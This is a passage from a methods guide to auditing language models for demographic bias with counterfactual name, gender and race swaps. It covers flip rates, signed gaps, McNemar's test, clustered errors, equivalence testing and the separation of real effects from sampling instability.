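Young and Matthews did this for two of their five models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. The models rated each patient from 1, the most urgent, to 5. In the name-only condition, a Black woman called Keisha might become a Black woman called Aaliyah. In the gender-only condition, Keisha kept her name but became a man. DeepSeek gives the cleaner comparison because all its runs used the same online service. The last column gives the ratio of flips in which the woman received the less urgent rating to flips in which the man did.

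| What changed | Flip rate for DeepSeek (%) | Women disadvantaged per man disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0 | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0 | 1.57 |
| Name only | 9.9 | 1.02 |

The ratio for name-only swaps shows only that changing the name did not shift the ratings in a consistent direction. It doesn't compare women with men, because the swaps left gender unchanged.

Young and Matthews also ran a condition in which they removed the name, age and gender from both versions of every case. The two versions should then have been identical, yet DeepSeek still rated 11.9 per cent of the pairs differently. Young and Matthews conclude that hiding these details left DeepSeek's flip rate largely unchanged. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek often gives different answers to the same text. This instability could account for nearly all the flips in the table, including those that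 followed a change of name, so the flip rates may not show that names matter almost as much as gender.

Instability can't explain the direction of the flips, though. They were evenly balanced (a ratio of 1.00) when the two versions were identical, but when the name and gender changed, the woman received the less urgent rating in about 765 of roughly 1,120 flips. DeepSeek's ratings may be unstable for the same borderline cases in both tests, with the patient's gender influencing which way they flip.

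The gender-only swap had a weaker effect than the full swap, although changing the name within a group had no consistent effect. This is probably because the gender-only swap keeps the original name, which can conflict with the new gender, as with a man called Keisha. Keeping the name can therefore weaken the cue, even though it may seem the more careful edit.

The results for Gemini are harder to interpret. Changing the gender alone flipped 19.2 per cent of ratings and changing the name alone 18.5 per cent, but changing both flipped only 11.7 per cent. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name reinforces the gender and steadies the prediction. However, they ran the single changes through a different online service from the main test and compared the results with ratings from the original service, so the switch may have caused many of the extra flips.

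### Four ways to signal the same race

A name is one way to convey race, and another cue may give a different result. Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. They started with 501 questions from users who wanted advice about health, salaries or the law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. A typical user asks whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, or what salary to request for a particular job. They chose questions for which the user's race and gender should not affect the answer.

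They conveyed race in these ways:

- a line stating the user's first name;
- a line stating the user's race, gender or both;
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group;
- a translation of the question into African American English.

The full set contained 14.8 million prompts. Nearly all used names or earlier conversations, because every question was paired with many names and many conversations. Only 14,440 prompts used dialect, one per question.

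For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it. They then used correlation to measure how similarly two cues shifted answers to the same questions. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns of shifts match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
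| Different collections of conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

In the last row, the answers shifted in almost the same way whether the cue indicated a Black or a White user. Most of the shift must therefore come from something the two versions share, such as the extra line or the earlier conversation. The same problem appears in Aljohani and colleagues' figures.

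The way these correlations are calculated probably exaggerates the differences between cues. Every shift uses the same set of answers without a cue, so random variation in those answers affects all the shifts and makes them look alike. Averaging over many names removes most of the remaining randomness from the name results. Dialect has only one version of each question, so its results are noisier, and its correlations would be lower even if it affected the models the same way names do.

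The comparison between Black and White users avoids most of this difficulty. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine, at least one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. For GPT-5.2, the averages also varied at least five times as much between cues as between repeated runs.

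They then calculated how often a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues. This happened in 23 of 71 comparisons for race (32.4 per cent) and in 22.6 per cent for gender. Tonneau and colleagues say that in these cases a tester using that cue would get the direction of the gap wrong, but that seems too strong. In two of the nine combinations, five of eight cues disagreed with the "majority", which would be impossible if every cue had favoured one group or the other. Some of the disagreements are presumably between cues that showed a gap and cues that showed no clear gap.

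Many of the gaps were also small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018, so the largest gap was less than 2 per cent. Names rarely gave a different result from the majority of cues, but three lists of names with nearly identical effects made up much of that majority. Even so, these findings are a good reason to report each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, instead of averaging them.

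### Dialect

In six of the nine combinations, answers to the dialect versions differed from the majority more often than answers for any other cue. Unlike the other cues, dialect changes the question itself. GPT-5 nano translated "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" as "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". A native speaker of African American English checked all 546 phrases from which the researchers built the questions and corrected two. An automatic comparison confirmed that every number was unchanged, but some place names had changed, with Chicago becoming "Chi-Town".

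One checker may not be enough for medical questions. In African American English, "done" usually marks an action as completed, so the translated sentence could suggest that the weight loss has stopped. A second native speaker could check whether the two versions describe the same symptoms.

Tonneau and colleagues compared dialect with Standard American English, as Hofmann and colleagues had done in 2024. The standard version doesn't identify the user as White the way a name or label does. If a model gives worse advice in response to the dialect, it may be responding to the race the dialect suggests or to any departure from standard English. Some models in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task favoured formal English, and a model like that could penalise dialect without inferring anything about race. Adding a regional dialect spoken mainly by White people would help separate these explanations,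 although it would also signal region and class.

A model can respond to a dialect without identifying the speaker's race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo2 to guess the race of users who wrote in African American English, it never answered "Black". Yet it recommended salaries about 8 per cent lower for them than for users who asked the same questions in standard English. This is evidence that the model responds to dialect, which would matter to a bank whose customers write in dialect, but it does not show that the model responds to perceived race.

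### Does the model read the cue as intended?

The most direct check is to show the model the same text and ask which group the person belongs to. The question goes in a separate run because it could reveal the purpose of the test. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to choose between Black, White and Unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to indicate a Black user.

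| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 (%) | OLMo2 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, three lists | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The figures for names are far below the 90 per cent that Gaebler and colleagues reported for their invented job applicants. Those applications included pronouns and other details besides the name. Applications also normally contain names, so the models may have picked up on a name there more readily than on a first name above a question about weight loss. The prompt for the check also allowed the models to answer "Unknown", which GPT-5.2 usually did when there was no cue.

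Names produced little difference between Black and White users in the main test, but the models rarely identified the Black users from their names. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat users they knew to be Black. Names that signal race more clearly would help, but the list that GPT-5.2 recognised best includes names such as Jamarcus and Shaquana, which may also signal class more strongly than Marcus or Naomi does.

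Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether the race a model inferred predicted its answers, after accounting for the intended race and the reading difficulty of the text. It did in seven of the nine combinations, and in those it had a larger effect than the intended race. This is only an association, since something else in the text could have influenced both the inferred race and the answers. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The earlier conversations raised reading difficulty by about five school grades and dialect lowered it by less than one, so part of the apparent effect of race may come from style.

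### Altering faces

Photographs are harder to edit than text because there is no single word to replace. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, developed an early method and tested it on a model that judged whether a person was smiling. They trained the model on celebrity photographs labelled for features such as makeup, beards and youth.

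1. Train a generator, G, that turns a code of 128 numbers, z, into a realistic face.
2. Train a second network to do the reverse and estimate the code for a given photograph.
3. Collect the codes for faces with and without a feature, such as heavy makeup, and find the boundary that best separates them.
4. Take the direction, d, that crosses this boundary most directly, and move a face's code along it to add or remove the feature.

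If f is the smile score, the effect of the feature is

average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

The smile score changed when the researchers altered features such as makeup and youth, although the mouths looked nearly the same to them. But adding or removing makeup sometimes also altered the hair or the beard, because these features go together in the celebrity photographs. The change in the beard, rather than the makeup, could therefore have changed the smile score.

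Denton and colleagues propose showing people the original and edited faces and asking what differs. In the smile test, viewers would need to agree that the expression had stayed the same and that nothing irrelevant had changed. The researchers inspected their own images but left a larger study for future work.

Viewers can report what changed, but the tester still has to decide which changes belong to the feature. Denton and colleagues accept changes in hair colour or baldness when they alter a person's apparent age, since those are part of looking older, but they treat a new hairstyle as a side effect when they add makeup. They chose not to alter gender because they saw no acceptable way to decide which changes belonged to it. The celebrity photographs show men and women with only a narrow range of appearances, so the edit would have produced a set of conventional signs such as makeup, long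 hair or a beard. They advise other researchers to avoid such edits and to alter only features that can be observed in a face.

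## Measuring the shift and its direction

Suppose the tester builds 1,000 counterfactual pairs from the bank's loan forms, each with a White-sounding name on one form and a Black-sounding name on the other. The bank's model decides on all 2,000 forms.

| | Approved with Black-sounding name | Refused with Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with White-sounding name | 500 | 60 |
| Refused with White-sounding name | 30 | 410 |

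Both versions get the same decision in 910 pairs. The other 90 pairs are discordant. In 60 of them the model approves only the version with the White-sounding name, and in 30 only the version with the Black-sounding name. Write n_W for the 60, n_B for the 30 and N for the number of pairs. Then

flip rate = (n_W + n_B)/N = 90/1,000 = 9 per cent

signed gap = (n_W − n_B)/N = 30/1,000 = 3 percentage points

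The flip rate is how often changing the name changes the decision, whichever group gains. The signed gap is the net loss to one group. Here are four invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| n_W | n_B | Flip rate (%) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 230 | 200 | 43 | 3 |

The flip rate is the same for the model with 45 flips each way and the bank's model, which favours White-sounding names. The bank's model also has the same gap as one that gives different decisions in 43 per cent of pairs, so neither measure is enough on its own. It is best to publish n_W and n_B, since readers can calculate both measures from them. Some researchers report φ, the correlation between the two sets of decisions. With 500 pairs approved twice and 410 refused twice, φ is 0.82 whether there are 45 flips each way or 60 one way and 30 the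 other, so it does not show the direction either.

The signed gap can also hide opposite effects in different kinds of cases. Suppose half the pairs are for small loans and half for large ones. Among the 500 small loans, n_W is 50 and n_B is 5, a gap of 9 points. Among the 500 large loans, n_W is 10 and n_B is 25, a gap of −3 points. The overall gap is still 3 points, but applicants with Black-sounding names do better on large loans.

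### Changes that stay on one side of the cut-off

Neither measure registers a fall from 0.80 to 0.73, because both scores are above the bank's cut-off. A tester who can see the scores can measure it directly. Write s_W and s_B for the scores of the two versions, and suppose that the score is the model's probability that the loan should be approved. Two signed measures are

mean score difference = average of (s_W − s_B)

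change in log-odds = average of {log[s_W/(1 − s_W)] − log[s_B/(1 − s_B)]}

A third measure, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, compares all the probabilities the model gives to the possible outcomes. Call the two sets of probabilities P and Q, and their average M. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the outcomes. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The three measures can rank the same cases differently.

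| s_W | s_B | Score difference | Change in log-odds | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.0036 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 0.015 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 2.30 | 0.0003 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.90 more than triples the probability of refusal, from 3 to 10 per cent. The log-odds reflect this increase, but the score difference is the same as for Greg and Jamal. However, the log-odds also give the most weight to the last row, where the change is too small to matter to any applicant. Divergence has no sign, so it would be the same if the White-sounding name had the lower score. It is most useful when there are more than two outcomes, such as approve, refuse and refer to a loan officer.

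In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. But the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few were close enough to zero for this shift to change the answer. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did. The shift is real, but it would matter mainly for biographies where the model gave the two occupations nearly even odds.

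Some of those swaps turned men into women and others turned women into men, so subtracting the original's score from the edited version's would have made their effects cancel out. Yang and colleagues therefore coded each swap's direction as +1 or −1 and used regression to estimate the effect of direction.

An "I don't know" option can also hide a shift. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability with every answer, on questions about people that the accompanying text doesn't answer. Jev chose "unknown" 99.5 per cent of the time, so its chosen answers showed hardly any bias, but the probabilities it gave to the other answers leaned towards the stereotype. That lean would matter little to a company that acts only on the chosen answer, but more to one that ranks people by the probabilities.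 Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so some very small shifts won't show up.

### McNemar's test

A gap of 3 points could be chance. If the name had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. In 90 tosses we expect 45 heads, with a standard deviation of √90/2 = 4.7. The observed 60 is 3.16 standard deviations above that. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

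χ² = (n_W − n_B)²/(n_W + n_B) = 30²/90 = 10.0

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.16 per cent of the time (p = 0.0016). Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, apply a continuity correction by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 29²/90 = 9.3.

The correction hardly matters with 90 discordant pairs, but it can matter with few. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, examined 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5 per cent level should give a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of samples. The plain test averaged 4.3 per cent and the corrected one only 1.9, so the corrected test also misses more real effects. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against both the correction and the "exact" version of the test, which has the same problem. For small samples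 they recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In one of their medical examples, with 7 discordant pairs one way and 1 the other, p is 0.070 for the exact test and 0.039 for mid-p.

The 910 concordant pairs don't appear in the formula because they cancel. The approval rate is (500 + 60)/1,000 for White-sounding names and (500 + 30)/1,000 for Black-sounding ones, and subtracting one from the other removes the 500. The 410 double refusals were never in either rate. Concordant pairs do affect the size of the gap, through N. If the same 90 discordant pairs had come from 100,000 applications, McNemar's statistic would still be 10.0, but the gap would be 0.03 points. The tester should therefore report an interval for the gap alongside the test. The standard error is

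√(n_W + n_B − (n_W − n_B)²/N)/N = √89.1/1,000 = 0.94 points

so the 95 per cent interval is 3 ± 1.85, or 1.15 to 4.85 points.

Treating the two versions as separate samples of 1,000 applicants would miss the effect, because the interval would run from −1.4 to 7.4 and include zero. The paired interval is narrower because most of the variation in decisions comes from differences between applications, and those differences are the same in both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

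### Repeated applications and repeated names

McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from only 200 applications, each with five pairs of names, and the five pairs from an application always gave the same result. The tester would then have 12 applications where the result favoured White-sounding names and 6 where it favoured Black-sounding ones. McNemar's statistic would fall from 10.0 to 6²/18 = 2.0, and the interval would widen to −1.1 to 7.1 points.

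Real cases usually fall between full agreement and independence. *Clustered standard errors* estimate how far the pairs from one application move together. If d is the difference for a pair and d̄ is the average difference over all pairs, the formula is

SE = (1/N) √(Σ over applications of [Σ over its pairs of (d − d̄)]²)

When the pairs from one application tend to deviate from the average in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the clustered standard error grows. In Miller's real examples from ordinary language model tests, it was between 1.1 and 3 times the simple standard error. The largest ratio came from a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

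Gao and colleagues had four pairs per job posting. They drew postings at random with replacement 2,000 times, keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95 per cent of those gaps formed their interval. This *cluster bootstrap* changed none of their main conclusions, but a tester can't know in advance whether it will. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

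Repeated names cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with six names, Greg, Todd and Brad scored 0.03 higher on average than Darnell, Tyrone and Jamal over the same 1,000 applications. A *permutation test* measures how strong this evidence is about names in general. There are 20 ways to divide six names into two labelled groups of three, and 4 of them give a gap of at least 0.03 in either direction, so p = 4/20 = 0.20. With three names per group, p can't go below 2/20 = 0.10, however many applications the tester runs. Four names per group would lower this minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03.

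A model with *random effects* handles names and applications together:

score = overall average + group effect + application effect + name effect + remainder

A random-effects model treats the names as a sample from all the names the tester might have used, estimates how much results vary between names within a group, and widens the interval for the group effect accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran fitted a model of this kind with 40 pairs of first and last names. Results varied very little between names within a group, and leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

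None of these methods helps if the groups of names are attached to different applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the schedule for assigning names accidentally gave the Black-sounding names weaker applications, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions against 3.39 for the White-sounding names. The raw gap was 0.42 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, against Black applicants. It shrank to 0.01 standard deviations when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications. A tester who gives each application only some of the names should check for this imbalance before looking at any gap.

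### Testing many groups at once

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three kinds of decision and three answer formats. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 per cent.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 36 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0014, and the bank's result of 0.0016 would just miss it. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/36. If the bank's result were second, its threshold would be 0.0028 and it would pass. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee,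 limiting the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. The weaker guarantee seems acceptable for a tester who is screening many groups and will follow up the results, but an accusation against a particular lender needs the stricter rule.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including any made separately for small and large loans. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects over all comparisons, not just those a user chooses to report.

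### Reading a null result

A tester who finds no significant gap may simply have run too few pairs. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true gap that a test would find with a given probability, usually 80 per cent. For McNemar's test at the 5 per cent level it is roughly

2.8 × √(flip rate/N)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent power. With a flip rate of 9 per cent and 1,000 pairs, this gives 2.7 points. The statistics package Stata's *power pairedproportions* command does the exact calculation. Finding a gap of 1 point with the same flip rate would take about 7,100 pairs. A high flip rate makes the test weaker, because flips in both directions add noise. At 43 per cent, 1,000 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.8 points. The tester won't know the flip rate in advance, so a small pilot is worthwhile.

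To show that a gap is too small to matter, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method. The tester chooses the largest gap that would be negligible, then tests the hypothesis that the true gap is above this margin and the hypothesis that it is equally far below zero. Rejecting both at the 5 per cent level is equivalent to the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lying within the margins.

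Suppose another lender's model has 47 flips one way and 43 the other. The gap is 0.4 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.16 to 1.96. The tester can barely conclude that any gap is negligible if the margin is 2 points, but the data are inconclusive if it is 1 point.

The conclusion depends on the margin, and a wide margin can make a substantial gap count as negligible. The first bank's 90 per cent interval runs from 1.45 to 4.55, so with a margin of 5 points its gap would be both statistically significant and "negligible". Yet among 50,000 applicants with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3 points means 1,500 fewer approvals. The tester should fix the margin before seeing the results and justify it by the harm a gap of that size would do to applicants.

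Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps published in an earlier study as their margins, so they tested whether those gaps carry over but not whether smaller ones would be harmless. For hiring ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, they narrowly ruled out an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants, as the data were consistent with an advantage of up to 0.084. For rankings of four candidates, the margin was 0.067 positions. They could not rule out a penalty that large with their first 150 sets of candidates, so they added 600 more, which lowered the bound to 0.052. In lending and medical triage, the smallest detectable ranking effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could go undetected there. These bounds are probably a little optimistic because they leave out variation between repeated runs.

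They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.05 at 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so they could not distinguish that gap from zero. This check takes little effort and catches mistakes in the code that a power formula would miss.

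### Small shifts with large effect sizes

Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation, so that they can compare results on different scales. For paired data, one common version is

d_z = average difference/standard deviation of the differences

Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers applicants' scores by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then d_z = 2, where by convention 0.8 already counts as large. But if scores vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average drop is only 0.07 of that standard deviation. d_z is high because the drops are consistent, even though they are small.

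Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found this in practice in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had 37 language models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of each employee's profile. They compared d_z with the shift divided by the standard deviation of 263 real employees' answers.

| Detail changed | Average size of d_z | Shift in human standard deviations |
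|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 |

For gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z, at 0.40, but a shift of only 0.10 human standard deviations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend that bias audits report the shift in human units. For the bank, the natural units are the spread of real applicants' scores and the number of loan decisions that change. If every score drops by 0.01, only applicants who originally scored between 0.60 and 0.61 lose the loan, but that could be many people if the bank's applicants cluster there.

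### When the output is free text

Some models produce text, such as a letter or advice, instead of a score. Yang and colleagues note that divergence between probabilities doesn't mean much for open-ended text, and many commercial models don't provide probabilities anyway. Counting differing words doesn't help either, because even two answers to the same prompt usually differ in wording.

The tester has to turn each text into something measurable, such as whether the letter offers a loan, the suggested interest rate or the number of extra documents requested. These facts are easier to defend than ratings of warmth or respect. If the tester needs ratings, the name and any pronouns in both letters should be replaced with placeholders so that the rater's own bias doesn't affect the result. This matters just as much when the rater is another language model. A sample of human ratings can show whether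 the model's ratings are reliable. The tester can then analyse the ratings as paired scores, ideally after averaging the scores of several letters for each version.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, counted stereotyped keywords in texts that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate was above 5 per cent for all four groups in stories and below 5 per cent for all four in personnel memos. They use this to show how the choice of prompt can decide whether an audit raises an alarm. But an alarm set at 5 per cent would measure how often stereotyped keywords appear in each group's texts rather than the gap between groups.

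Discarding refusals, which audits often treat as missing data, can hide bias. Suppose the model declines to write an advice letter for 40 applicants with Black-sounding names and 5 with White-sounding names. A tester who drops those pairs and compares the remaining letters might find them equally helpful, and would miss that 35 more applicants with Black-sounding names got no letter. The simplest solution is to count a refusal as an unfavourable outcome and also report the refusal rate for each group.

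## Separating the shift from ordinary instability

The bank's model gave different decisions in 90 of the 1,000 pairs. Some of those pairs might have differed even if both forms had the same name, because many models give different answers when run twice on the same input. Others might have differed after any edit to the form, such as changing "full-time position" to "full-time job". A tester has to rule out both causes, each with its own comparison, before attributing the differences to the names.

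### Rerunning the same input

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" has 0.1, the model will refuse the same application in about one run out of ten. The *instability floor* is how often two runs on the same input produce different decisions.

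Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated their floor from ten runs of each of sixteen patient cases. In each run they recorded six yes-or-no actions by the medical agent, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if the agent admits a patient in seven of the ten runs, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree. Over all cases and actions, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, which gives a floor of 8.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.6 to 11.7.

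The average combines actions with very different rates. The decision to send a patient to intensive care changed in 2.2 per cent of pairs, and the decision to advise caution with controlled drugs changed in 17.9 per cent. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so part of the disagreement may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21.

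Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. An earlier measurement of the first model, using only four cases, put its floor at 13.6 per cent. So a tester can't use a floor measured on another model or decision, and a handful of cases won't give a reliable one.

The same check works for scores. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reran their simulated survey respondents without changing anything, noise alone produced an average d_z of about 0.09 with 100 respondents, about half of the 0.17 they reported for a change of gender.

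### How much a real effect adds

It seems natural to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the rest the effect of the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this goes wrong. Suppose the model approves an application with probability p_W under a White-sounding name and p_B under a Black-sounding one. With one run of each version, the decisions differ if the model approves only the first or only the second:

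flip probability = p_W(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_W) = p_W + p_B − 2p_W p_B

Two runs of the first version differ with probability 2p_W(1 − p_W), and two runs of the second with probability 2p_B(1 − p_B). The average of these two floors is

average floor = p_W(1 − p_W) + p_B(1 − p_B) = p_W + p_B − p_W² − p_B²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

flip probability − average floor = p_W² + p_B² − 2p_W p_B = (p_W − p_B)²

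Changing the name therefore raises the flip probability above the average of the two floors by only the square of the change in approval probability. If the approval probability falls by 3 percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.87, the two floors are 18.00 and 22.62 per cent. Their average is 20.31 per cent, and the flip probability is 20.40 per cent, only 0.09 of a percentage point higher.

The example also shows why the floor has to come from both versions. If a tester reran only the White-named form, the floor would be 18.00, and the flip rate of 20.40 would exceed it by 2.4 points. If the tester reran only the Black-named form, the flip rate would be 2.2 points below the floor.

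Suppose that the Black-sounding name lowers the approval probability by 3 points for every application in the 1,000-pair test. The flip rate would rise only from a floor of 8.91 per cent to 9.00 per cent. Detecting that rise would take roughly 800,000 pairs, even if the tester knew the floor exactly. But the signed gap is the full 3 points, and McNemar's test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with about 800 pairs. The test did detect a gap in the bank's data (p = 0.0016). Instability doesn't invalidate McNemar's test, because random flips are equally likely to go either way when the name has no effect.

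So a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness. In DeepSeek's emergency ratings, for example, Young and Matthews found almost the same flip rate for identical texts as for a change of name and gender, but only the change produced flips that mostly went against the woman.

Over many applications, the excess is the average of the squared effects, so it grows when the effects are uneven. If the 3-point average came from a tenth of the applications losing 30 points each, the excess would be 0.9 points instead of 0.09. If half the applications gained 30 points and half lost 30, the flip rate would be 9 points above the floor, but the signed gap would be zero. The floor comparison detects effects that the signed test misses only when those effects are large and in opposite directions.

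The flip rate and McNemar's test both miss small effects that run in opposite directions. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases and shifted every case by up to 10 points in the same direction, McNemar's test detected the shift 94 per cent of the time. When half the cases moved each way, it detected the shift 5 per cent of the time. The flip rate was less than a point above the floor in both conditions. Finding such effects requires repeated runs of both versions of each application, or a good guess about which kinds of application to analyse separately.

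### Temperature zero

The most obvious way to reduce the noise is to turn off random sampling. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the sampler always picks the most likely one. Setting it to zero removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and cut it from 23.8 to 2.7 per cent in the fourth. Repeated answers from a model they reached through an online service still differed in about 2 per cent of comparisons.

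The remaining variation comes from the calculations behind the probabilities. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that online services process requests in batches, whose size can change the order of the additions. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these rounding differences matter mostly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

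In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) held a language model, its input records and its cut-off fixed and changed only the arithmetic. Going from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers changed none of 204,204 decisions. A faster format with coarser rounding changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the people affected were only partly the same. It changed none of the audit results that Zhang and Chu had planned to check.

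Compressing a larger model to 8-bit numbers had a bigger effect. The compressed model selected 54 per cent of people instead of 45, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's limit of 5. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed model also failed the audit. A tester should still use the bank's configuration, because a different one may approve a different share of applicants.

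The same goes for temperature. Suppose the bank's system samples its answers, and approves an application with probability 0.52 under one name and 0.48 under the other. At temperature zero it would always approve the first and always refuse the second, so a 4-point difference would look like a 100-point difference. A larger drop, from 0.95 to 0.85, would not show up at all, because the system would approve the application under both names.

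### Majority votes and shared seeds

Another approach is to run each version several times and take the majority decision. With five runs per vote, the first model's floor fell from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent. Most of it remained because the decisions in some cases were split almost evenly, and the majority of five runs still often changes from one vote to the next in those cases.

Voting also distorts the effect. If a name lowers the approval probability from 0.90 to 0.87, the probability that a majority of five runs approves falls by only 0.9 points. If the same 3-point drop is from 0.515 to 0.485, the majority probability falls by 5.6 points. Averaging the five decisions avoids this distortion and requires no extra runs.

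A *seed* is a number that fixes the sampler's random draws, so two runs with the same seed get the same draws. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves if it is below the approval probability, which is 0.60 for one name and 0.57 for the other. With separate draws, the decisions differ in 48.6 per cent of pairs. With a shared draw, they differ only when the number lands between 0.57 and 0.60, which happens in 3 per cent of pairs and always favours the first name.

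Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove that shared draws reduce noise when two models answer the same two-option questions. In their experiments, this cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. They compared models rather than prompts, but the reasoning should carry over to two versions of an application.

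In their pain-management study, Young and Matthews found no benefit from fixing the seed in 11 of the 22 set-ups that accepted one, including every set-up in which the model reasoned at length before answering. Long answers probably gain so little because, once two answers differ by a single token, the later random draws apply to different text.

Shared seeds can also make the floor misleading. In that study, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9 per cent of reruns with a new seed. When the patient's stated race or sex changed, the decision changed in 5.7 per cent of cases with the same seed and 19.3 per cent with a different seed. The 19.3 per cent figure is the one to compare with the floor, because both were measured across different seeds. Using the 5.7 per cent figure would wrongly suggest that changing the patient's race or sex made the model more stable.

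### Changes of wording that should not matter

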